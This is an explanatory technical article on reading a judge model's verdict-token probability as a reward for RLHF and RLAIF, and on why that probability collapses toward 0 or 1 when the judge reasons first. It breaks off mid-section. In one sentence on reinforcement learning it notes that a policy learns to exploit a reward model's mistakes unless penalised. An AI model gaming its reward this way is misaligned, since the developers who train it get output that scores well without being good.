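# Using a judge model's verdict probability as a reward, and why it collapses when the judge reasons first

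## Reward models, judges and token probabilities

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another language model's output by writing a verdict, such as "Yes" for a good response or "A" for the better of two. Developers use these judges to rank responses and to train new models, and a number is more useful than a word for both. The easiest number to get is the probability the judge gave to its verdict. This probability has fine gradations when the judge answers immediately, but it tends to lose them when the judge writes out its reasoning first.

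### Why training on preferences needs a reward model

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that good demonstrations are expensive, that a fixed set cannot adapt as people's wishes change, and that qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct example to copy. It is easier to compare responses than to write them. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. The question has no factually correct answer, but a reader can still choose. A model can learn from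 such choices even when both answers are wrong and the annotator picks the less wrong one.

Comparisons alone are not enough to train a model, because it keeps producing new responses that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons and use it to score the new responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

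The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, and doubling the gap from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. The logarithm of p/(1−p), called the log-odds, recovers the gap from the probability p, so differences that look negligible near 1 are easy to see on that scale. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

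Developers train the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the annotators' comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

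### A numerical output layer or a written verdict

The usual way to get a score from a language model is to replace its final layer, which predicts text, with a much smaller one. The new layer takes the hidden state at the last token, which is the model's internal representation of the whole input, and reduces it to a single number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers call this kind of model a discriminative, or scalar, reward model.

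A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts text. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pairwise form, in which the judge reads an instruction, the user's prompt and two responses, then predicts a label, "A" or "B". Training raises the probability of the label that matches the human choice. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge "Is this response good?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In both forms, the preference token is the single token that gives the verdict.

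One argument for the generative design is that adding a new scoring layer changes the model's task, which can distort what the model learned in pretraining and weaken it on unfamiliar data (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Pan, Liang and Lin also object that a bare score comes without an explanation, whereas a written critique can be read. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to be less accurate than the existing kind on reward-model benchmarks. But on one such benchmark, RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that a plain generative judge scored 3.2 percentage points higher than a plain discriminative one built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That is one comparison on one base model, by researchers who were building a generative judge.

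### Logits, softmax and decoding

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = e^(logit of that token) / sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

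Suppose a judge is about to output its verdict, and the logit is 3 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and far lower for every other token. The probability of "Yes" is then about e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. When only two tokens have non-negligible probability, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ applied to the difference between their logits, so a difference of 2 gives 0.88, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

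Decoding turns these probabilities into a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so this judge would write "Yes" in about 88 runs out of 100. Before the softmax, the model divides all the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the logits and lowers the probability of "Yes" to 0.73, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.98. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

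Lambert mentions temperature 0 as a common trick for making a judge's ratings less variable. But at temperature 0, a judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 writes the same verdict as one that gives it 0.99. Sampling the verdict a hundred times and counting would recover the difference, but reading the probability directly gives the same information from a single pass through the model. A reward computed this way is a token-probability reward.

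### Judging after a chain of thought

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem step by step before it answers. When a judge writes one before its verdict, the text is called its reasoning trace. The practice dates back at least to MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark whose judge prompt calls for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, describes both a judge that predicts the token "A" or "B" directly and one that reasons first, which it learned to do from rationales written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

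Reasoning changes what the verdict's probability measures. A judge that answers at once gives P(verdict | response). If it reasons first, the probability becomes P(verdict | response, trace), because a model bases each token on the text it has already written. The trace is randomly sampled, so a second run can produce a different trace and a different probability.

In Feng and colleagues' procedure, the judge first samples a thought about the response. The program then appends the question "Is this response good?" and runs the model once over the entire text, including the thought, to read off the probability of "Yes". The judge never has to write the word, so the program avoids cases where a judge fails to follow the required format.

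Reasoning can improve a judge's accuracy. Wang and colleagues' reasoning model scored 6.9 points higher on RM-Bench than the plain generative judge built on the same Llama model. It was also trained on three rounds of half a million unlabelled examples each, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

### Two uses of a reward

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the response with the highest score. The model that wrote them doesn't change. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect the choice. Ties make the selection worse, however, and judges that write their ratings as text produce many of them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that generative judges often gave several of four candidate responses the same rating.

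The second use is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. Training then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the policy will otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

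Reinforcement learning needs a standard for what counts as a high score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, takes that standard from the group. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i, the number that sets the direction and strength of its update, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

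where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division (along with a separate correction for response length) and leaves

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

The example below applies both versions to a group of four responses with a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.255.

| Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
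|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

The same pattern in a thousandth of the range would be 0.9999, 0.9997, 0.9996 and 0.9992. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be a thousand times smaller and the group would barely affect training. With it, they would be the same as before, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The division therefore magnifies small differences whether they are meaningful or noise.

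Researchers disagree about whether that trade-off is a good one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats the division as a bias because very easy and very hard prompts produce rewards that hardly vary, and dividing by such a small number can make the updates unstable. Lambert replies in effect that some of those prompts are the most instructive, because only one response out of many is correct, and that dropping the division gives them less weight.

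Neither version gets a training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) finds no useful signal left when all responses earn a reward of 1. For rewards that are only 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G−k))/G when k of the G responses earn a 1. In a group of eight, this is 0.5 if four responses earn a 1, 0.33 if one does, and 0 if all or none do. Graded rewards can still differ between responses when every verdict in the group is "Yes".

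### Measuring a judge's probabilities

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that verdicts with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by probability and averages the gap between mean probability and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of verdicts in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better for both measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case, such as a good response or a correct verdict, scores higher than a random negative one.

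ECE can improve while AUROC stays the same. A judge that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.99 to every verdict has an ECE of 0.19. If it attached 0.8 to every verdict instead, its ECE would be 0, but its AUROC would still be 0.5, no better than chance, because a constant probability does not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. *Who can we trust?* (2026) improves calibration by adjusting a judge's temperature to minimise ECE against human judgments. This changes how extreme the judge's probabilities are without changing how its verdicts rank by probability.

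Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it appears first or second in the prompt. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to avoid this bias, but the judge may still show it.

### The problem

The probability of the preference token can be used as a graded reward. It takes only a single pass through the judge to compute, and it can separate responses that would receive the same written verdict. Reasoning first usually improves the verdict, but by the end of its reasoning the judge has generally settled on an answer, so the probability of the preference token goes almost to 0 or 1. This effect is called probability collapse. Adding reasoning to improve the judge can therefore remove the gradations that made the probability useful as a reward.

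## Reading a reward from the verdict token

If a judge answers without reasoning first, computing the reward takes one pass through the model, or two when the judge compares a pair of responses. Deciding which number to read is harder. Most current practice goes back to three papers published in 2024, one of which had circulated since 2023. Their readouts (rules for turning the judge's output into a number) are the probability of "Yes" for a single response, the probability of "A" against "B" for a pair, and the average of a rating scale weighted by the probability of each rating.

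### The procedure

For a pairwise judge the steps are as follows.

1. Write a prompt that contains the user's request, both responses and the question, and stop where the verdict belongs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, end their prompt with "Preferred Response=".
2. Choose one token for each verdict, such as "A" and "B", and tell the judge what each one means.
3. Run the model once over the prompt and take the logits for the next token.
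4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.
5. Renormalise, which means dividing the probability of each allowed token by the sum for all allowed tokens.
6. Swap the two responses, repeat steps 3 to 5, and average the two probabilities that belong to the same response.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Response X advises blotting the stain with cold water, and response Y advises scrubbing it with hot water. The logits below are invented, and every token not listed has negligible probability.

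| | X shown first, as "A" | X shown second, as "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "A" | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Logit of "B" | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Logit of "The" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "A" | 0.736 | 0.384 |
| Probability of "B" | 0.164 | 0.573 |
| Probability of "The" | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| Renormalised probability for X | 0.818 | 0.599 |

In the first order, X gets 0.736 / (0.736 + 0.164), or 0.818. In the second, it gets 0.573 / (0.573 + 0.384), or 0.599. X's reward is the average, 0.71, and Y's is the remaining 0.29. Without step 5, the rewards would be 0.65 and 0.27, because some of the probability went to "The", which could have started a sentence instead of a verdict.

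With only two allowed tokens, a program can skip the full softmax and apply σ to the difference between their logits (1.5 and 0.4 here). The result doesn't measure how much probability the judge gave to other tokens.

### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, judge solutions to problems that have a right answer. Their prompt gives the problem x and one solution y, then asks "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is

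r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

When the judge scores a single response, there is no order to swap, so one pass is enough. Zhang and colleagues use the verdict's probability instead of the written verdict because it reflects the judge's confidence, which makes ranking errors less likely.

The judge is trained with the ordinary next-token loss, which is −log P("Yes") for a correct solution and −log P("No") for an incorrect one, with equal numbers of each. A second term, the loss for writing correct solutions, trains the same model to solve problems as well as check them. This term has a weight of 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for two word-manipulation tasks. It improved the judging on every task, although too much of it made the judging worse.

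The training data for school mathematics came from about 7,200 problems in GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each. In best-of-n tests, the judge that answered directly did about as well as a discriminative judge or slightly better, and it beat a prompted off-the-shelf model. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 73% to 93.4% of GSM8K problems solved, came from a version that reasons first and averages over 32 reasoning traces.

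It makes sense that the direct version gained so little over the discriminative one, because Zhang and colleagues' discriminative judge also passes the logit of a single token through σ. The main difference is that the discriminative judge uses a special token with no prior meaning, whereas "Yes" and "No" already have meaning for the model.

Later work applies the same readout to other kinds of output. Pan and colleagues describe process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer and can use the probability of tokens such as "yes", "no" or "neutral". Feng and colleagues extend the readout to open-ended responses, but their judge reasons before giving its verdict.

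### The probability of "A" against "B"

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, apply the same idea to pairs. For a request x and responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

L = −log P(correct label | x, y₁, y₂)

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of GRAM-R², starts from the same loss. Both groups built judges on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. None of the judges in the table reasons before its verdict. Guessing would score 50%, and the middle column is comparable only between rows that name the same dataset.

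| Judge | Test pairs from the named dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, UltraFeedback | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Discriminative, trained on Unified-Feedback | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Generative, trained on Unified-Feedback | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Generative with label smoothing, Unified-Feedback | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM, Unified-Feedback | 70.4% | 85.1% |

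The first row shows the risk of prompting a small model and trusting its first token. On UltraFeedback, a large set of general instructions, the untrained judge barely beat chance. The same model reached 67.8% when it reasoned and voted, and scored higher still when it was trained on preferences without reasoning. A larger model depends less on training and reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Google's PaLM 2 Large matched human choices between summaries 76.1% of the time when it answered directly, without training as a judge. Reasoning added only 1.4 points with the same basic instructions. These tests were probably easier, because they kept only pairs on which the human annotators were highly confident.

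Training a judge on one dataset can leave it much less accurate on others. When Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, their judge was about 94% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's reasoning questions it fell to 70.8%, below the 76.6% of an untrained judge that reasoned first. The discriminative model did worse than guessing on those questions. A policy in training keeps producing responses unlike those in the judge's data, so the lower figure is more relevant for a reward.

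GRAM adds two things to the basic recipe. Before seeing any preferences, the model learns to write both responses of a pair from the request alone, which requires no labels. Then, during preference training, label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target from the right label to the wrong one:

L = −[(1 − ε) log P("A") + ε log P("B")]

Here "A" is the right label. Write Δ for the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". With two labels, P("A") = σ(Δ) and P("B") = σ(−Δ), and since log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, the loss becomes

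L = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores. The second penalises large gaps, so the loss for a pair is lowest where P("A") = 1 − ε. Without the second term, the loss would keep falling as Δ grows, and training would keep pushing the probability closer to 1. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which makes the target probability 0.9, equivalent to a logit gap of 2.2.

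The GRAM paper calls smoothing critical, but smoothing alone raised the plain generative judge's score by just 0.7 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 0.8 on another benchmark. Most of GRAM's advantage must therefore come from the unlabelled stage or from combining it with smoothing. Accuracy is also a poor test of how smoothing affects the reward, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls.

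### Soft labels and expected ratings

Lee and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model takes over the human annotators' job of comparing responses. Their judge labels responses "1" and "2", and they keep the averaged probability p as a soft label instead of rounding it to a verdict. A separate, discriminative reward model then learns from the soft labels with the loss

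L = −[p log σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

This loss is lowest when r₁ − r₂ = log(p/(1−p)). A label of 0.6 therefore gives a target score gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.2, so the judge's uncertainty about a pair carries over into the reward model. Label smoothing uses the same formula with p fixed at 0.9 for every pair, so it prevents overconfidence but can't distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

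For harmlessness, the best prompt gave the judge two worked examples and didn't ask for reasoning. With this prompt, the judge agreed with human choices 72.1% of the time. Human raters found 88% of responses harmless after the policy was trained on the judge's preferences, compared with 76% after training on human preferences and 64% before either kind of training. The judge-trained policies for summarising and helpful dialogue roughly matched those trained on human feedback, but their labels came from prompts that asked for reasoning.

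The same paper introduced direct RLAIF, which drops the separate reward model and uses the judge's score during training. The judge reads one response and a request to rate it from 1 to 10, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". The program reads the probability of each rating, renormalises over the ten and computes

s(y) = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

It then rescales s to run from −1 to 1. If a judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score before rescaling is 7.1. If the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped, it is 6.9, although the most likely written rating is 7 in both cases. The probability of "Yes" is the simplest such average, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0.

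Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF with a much smaller judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a separate reward model on labels from the same judge. Trained policies tend to write longer responses, which raters like. After controlling for length, the figures were 65% and 59%. In helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

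These are the most useful results here for anyone planning to train on token probabilities, because they test the trained policy and not just the judge's agreement with people. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that agreed with human choices more often produced the worse policy. It was trained on labels from a basic prompt without reasoning and agreed with human choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the reward model trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning.

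### Turning a comparison into a reward for one response

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and a pairwise judge only gives one for a pair. The usual solution is to compare every response with the same reference response. GRAM generates a reference y_ref with a language model and defines the reward as

r(x, y) = ½ [P("A" | y first, y_ref second) + P("B" | y_ref first, y second)]

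The paper's text calls this a log-probability, but the formula averages plain probabilities, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Mahan and colleagues use the log-odds instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

log(p/(1−p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

where p is the probability that y beats the reference. In group-relative training this has a convenient consequence. Every response to a prompt has the same r(x, y_ref) subtracted from its score, and so does the group's mean, so the reference drops out of the advantages altogether.

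When the reward is the plain probability, the choice of reference strongly affects how well it separates responses. Take two responses with hidden scores of 4 and 5. Against a reference scoring 0, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.993, only 0.011 apart. Against a reference scoring 4.5, they are 0.38 and 0.62. When every response is much better than the reference, all the probabilities are close to 1, so a reference sampled early in training may need replacing as the policy improves.

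The log-odds remove the reference's effect on the ranking only if the judge's preferences fit a single scale. If the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can reproduce its choices, and changing the reference may reverse the ranking.

For best-of-n sampling, Wang and colleagues pick one candidate at random as the reference and give it a score of 0.5. With eight candidates, comparing each of the others with the reference in both orders takes 14 passes, whereas comparing every pair would take 56. They tested selection from up to 244 candidates, using a separate reward model as the standard for scoring the choices. The baseline judges' choices began to get worse beyond roughly 50 candidates, but GRAM largely avoided this decline.

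### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, use the log-probability of the verdict token as the reward, so that response A gets log P("A") and response B gets log P("B"). They then pass the difference through σ, which gives

σ(log P("A") − log P("B")) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

This is the renormalised probability again, reached by a different route. (Their judge writes a short explanation first, but the algebra is the same either way.)

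When the program uses only two verdict tokens and renormalises their probabilities, all three scales rank responses scored in a single pass the same way. The choice of scale therefore matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n sampling. The two probabilities in each pair below differ by 0.09.

| Two responses' probabilities | Gap in log-probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
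| 0.45 and 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

Log-probability magnifies differences between bad responses but leaves those between good ones small, which makes it less useful late in training, when most responses are good. Log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1 equally, but they are unbounded. A response with a probability of 0.99999 has log-odds of 11.5, enough to dominate the average of a small group. Plain probability is the safer choice when differences near 0 and 1 are mostly noise, and log-odds are better when those differences reflect quality.

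Some differences in a judge's confidence don't reflect differences in quality. Zang and colleagues measured how changes that shouldn't matter affect a judge's confidence in the better response. When they added a meaningless web link to the user's prompt, the confidence of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell on average by 0.24 times the standard deviation of the change. Such a shift can change a reward computed from probabilities without changing any written verdict.

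### Probability on the wrong tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually treats "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space as different tokens, so the reward code should add up the probabilities, not the logits, of each verdict's spellings. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "Yes", 0.25 for " Yes", 0.30 for "No" and 0.01 for " No". Counting only the versions without a space gives a reward of 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. Counting both versions gives 0.65 / 0.96, or 0.68.

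Rating scales have a related problem. Some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the next token covers both the worst rating and the best. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this. In formats such as "A", the letter comes after the opening brackets, so the program has to supply those brackets before it reads the probability, or it will read the wrong position.

Renormalising can also hide the fact that a judge isn't answering the question. If "A" has a probability of 0.002 and "B" has 0.001, the renormalised value for "A" is 0.67, the same as for a judge that puts 0.67 on "A" and 0.33 on "B". But in the first case, 99.7% of the probability is on other tokens. Recording the total probability of the allowed tokens reveals this problem, and a low total is a reason to check the prompt. Fine-tuning on the verdict tokens largely fixes the problem because it trains the judge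 to put its probability on them.

Zang and colleagues' prompt allows a third verdict, "C", for responses of equal quality, but their formula uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B". If a judge gives "A" 0.05, "B" 0.01 and "C" 0.94, its verdict is almost certainly a tie, yet the formula returns 0.83 for A. Counting a tie as half a win would give 0.05 + 0.47, or 0.52.

### Order effects

Lee and colleagues tested position bias by showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position twice. PaLM 2 Large did so for 18% of pairs, Small for 21% and Extra-Small for 56%. When the large model repeated a position, it nearly always chose the first, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. These judges reasoned before answering, so the rates for direct answers may differ.

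Averaging the probabilities over both orders reduces the bias but doesn't always recover the probability the judge would give without it. Suppose a response's log-odds would be d without the bias, and being shown first adds a constant b. Its log-odds are then d + b when it is shown first and d − b when it is shown second. In the wine-stain example these are 1.5 and 0.4, so d is 0.95 and b is 0.55. Averaging the log-odds cancels b and gives σ(0.95), or 0.72, which is close to the 0.71 from averaging the probabilities.

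The two methods diverge when position bias is strong. If d is 1 and b is 4, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.047, and their average is 0.52, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives σ(1), or 0.73. Real position bias is unlikely to be exactly constant, but a strongly biased judge will produce many averaged probabilities near 0.5, and averaging log-odds is easy to try before replacing the judge.

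Order effects may also account for part of direct RLAIF's success. Lee and colleagues credit its lead over the separate reward model to the policy getting its scores straight from the judge and to those scores not going out of date as the policy changes. But the separate reward model learned from comparisons by Extra-Small, the judge that chose the same position in both orderings for more than half of all pairs. Direct RLAIF asked the same judge to rate one response at a time, so order couldn't bias the ratings. The small judge also reasoned before its comparisons but not before its ratings, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

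## Why reasoning first pushes the probability to 0 or 1

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported the collapse after reading a judge's verdict probabilities with and without a chain of thought. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they had a language model compare pairs of responses. Each prompt contained a conversation, one of 16 written principles and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The normalised probabilities of the two options became soft labels for a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues later used this approach in RLAIF.

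When the judge answered directly, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and using them as soft labels gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step, however, it usually named the better option in its reasoning, so the probability of the letter that followed was close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues concluded that they could not get soft labels from a reasoning judge without sampling several traces per label, so they clamped the probabilities to a narrower range instead.

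The paper's diagnosis is a few sentences long and doesn't include a measured distribution of the verdict probabilities. The two judges also differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned first. The direct judge was a pretrained model, while the reasoning judge had been fine-tuned on human feedback, which may by itself have made the probabilities more extreme.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) found the same pattern in ordinary question answering. It measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. One problem asks for the price of 16 glasses if one costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. When Google's PaLM 2 Large answered without any working, it gave the wrong price, $60, with gaps of 0.03 to 0.06. When it worked through the arithmetic, it gave the right price, $64, with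 a gap of 0.994.

Wang and Zhou used this effect to raise accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 44% to 72% by picking the most confident of ten answers. This worked largely because the most confident answer nearly always came with reasoning. The effect is less desirable in a judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call it sharpening, meaning that the judge starts out uncertain and loses that uncertainty as it commits to one reasoning trace. The spread of the judgment distribution was smaller with reasoning in every judge for which they measured it.

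### Where the uncertainty goes

Let q be the probability of "A" after one particular trace, so q varies from run to run. Let p be the average of q over all the traces the judge might write. This is the marginal probability that a run ends in "A".

If "A" counts as 1 and "B" as 0, the variance of the verdict is p(1−p). It is 0 when the verdict is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. After a given trace, the remaining variance is q(1−q). Its average over traces, written E[ ], is

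E[q(1−q)] = E[q] − E[q²]

By definition E[q] = p, and the variance of q is Var(q) = E[q²] − p². Substituting both gives

E[q(1−q)] = p − p² − Var(q)

and therefore

p(1−p) = E[q(1−q)] + Var(q)

E[q(1−q)] is the uncertainty that remains at the verdict token once the trace is complete. Var(q) measures how much q varies between traces. A judge that answers directly writes no trace, so Var(q) is 0 and all the uncertainty is at the token. If reasoning drives every q to 0 or 1, E[q(1−q)] becomes 0 and all the uncertainty is in Var(q). The verdict may still vary from one sample to the next, but only because the traces differ.

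Suppose a judge reasons about the two wine-stain responses in 10 separate traces. After reasoning, it assigns the cold-water advice a probability of 0.99 in 7 traces and 0.01 in the other 3.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability p | 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 | 0.696 |
| Uncertainty at the token, E[q(1−q)] | 0.99 × 0.01 after every trace | 0.010 |
| Disagreement between traces, Var(q) | 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.99 − 0.01)² | 0.202 |
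| Total, p(1−p) | 0.696 × 0.304 | 0.212 |

The two terms add up to the total, and the choice of trace accounts for about 95% of it. The judge's average probability moderately favors the cold-water advice, but any single reading is either 0.99 or 0.01.

These readings are correct on average, so a reward based on them is noisy but unbiased. Their standard deviation is 0.449. A reward that is 1 when the judge writes "A" and 0 when it writes "B" has a standard deviation of 0.460, so using the probability instead of the written verdict barely reduces the noise.

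*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives evidence that real models behave this way, although on science questions rather than judging. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reasoned through each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions 64 times. In a typical run that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the odds in favour of the chosen letter over the next best were still at least 780 million to one. If the model's uncertainty showed up at the answer token, its confidence should have been lower in these runs. Bahuguna set the thresholds for this test in advance and applied them to 69 held-out questions.

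Bahuguna infers that the variation comes from which chain of thought the model wrote, but did not measure this directly. The decomposition supports the inference, because tokens drawn at such odds would almost never differ by chance. Most of the disagreement must therefore arise earlier in the text.

### Greedy decoding shows only one trace

Greedy decoding involves no sampling, so it produces the same reasoning trace each time. Suppose 52% of a judge's sampled traces favor one response and 48% favor the other, and the split depends on a single early word. Greedy decoding picks the 52% word, the rest of the reasoning follows from it, and the verdict probability is 0.99 on every run. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 to get steadier ratings will see no sign that the comparison was nearly even.

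The greedy trace can even end in the minority verdict. For example, a judge might begin with one of four words. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "A", while the other three have 0.2 each and always lead to "B". Greedy decoding returns "A" every time, although 60% of sampled traces end in "B".

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such turning points in answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token of a greedy answer, they tried the likely alternatives and sampled the rest of the text many times. For one trivia question, most continuations led to the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. From then on, nearly all led to Mia Sara, which was wrong. The final tokens alone would show a confident wrong answer and no sign that the right one had earlier been more likely.

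Wang, Zhang and Choi also decoded their judges' reasoning greedily, which gave one trace per prompt. Their spreads therefore measure the uncertainty left after that trace, not how often another trace would have reversed the verdict.

### Does the verdict token just repeat the trace?

Bai and colleagues' explanation was that the reasoning names an option and the verdict repeats it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested a version of this in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, answer questions about photographs. They masked every mention of its answer in the reasoning, then recomputed the probability of that answer. The scores below show how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random.

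| Condition | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Reasoning, mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |

Masking the answer in the reasoning trace reversed most of the harm that reasoning had done to the verdict probability, while masking the same number of random tokens did little. Length doesn't explain the harm, because longer traces went with lower confidence. The result is less clear in mathematics, where masking random tokens also did substantial damage, probably because it broke the calculation. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the conclusion stated in a trace is what degrades the probability after it.

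The clearest measurement on a judge comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), which studied fact-checking judges that read evidence about a claim and classify it as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. The judges often chose "supporting" or "refuting" when the dataset's label was "conflicting". Xu tried to tell from the token probabilities whether "conflicting" had been a close second.

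The first attempt failed for a reason unrelated to collapse. Xu asked for a single letter as the verdict, but the main alternatives to that letter were punctuation marks and fragments of further text, so the probabilities reflected different ways of continuing the text rather than competition between verdicts. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. The letter also wasn't always the first token.

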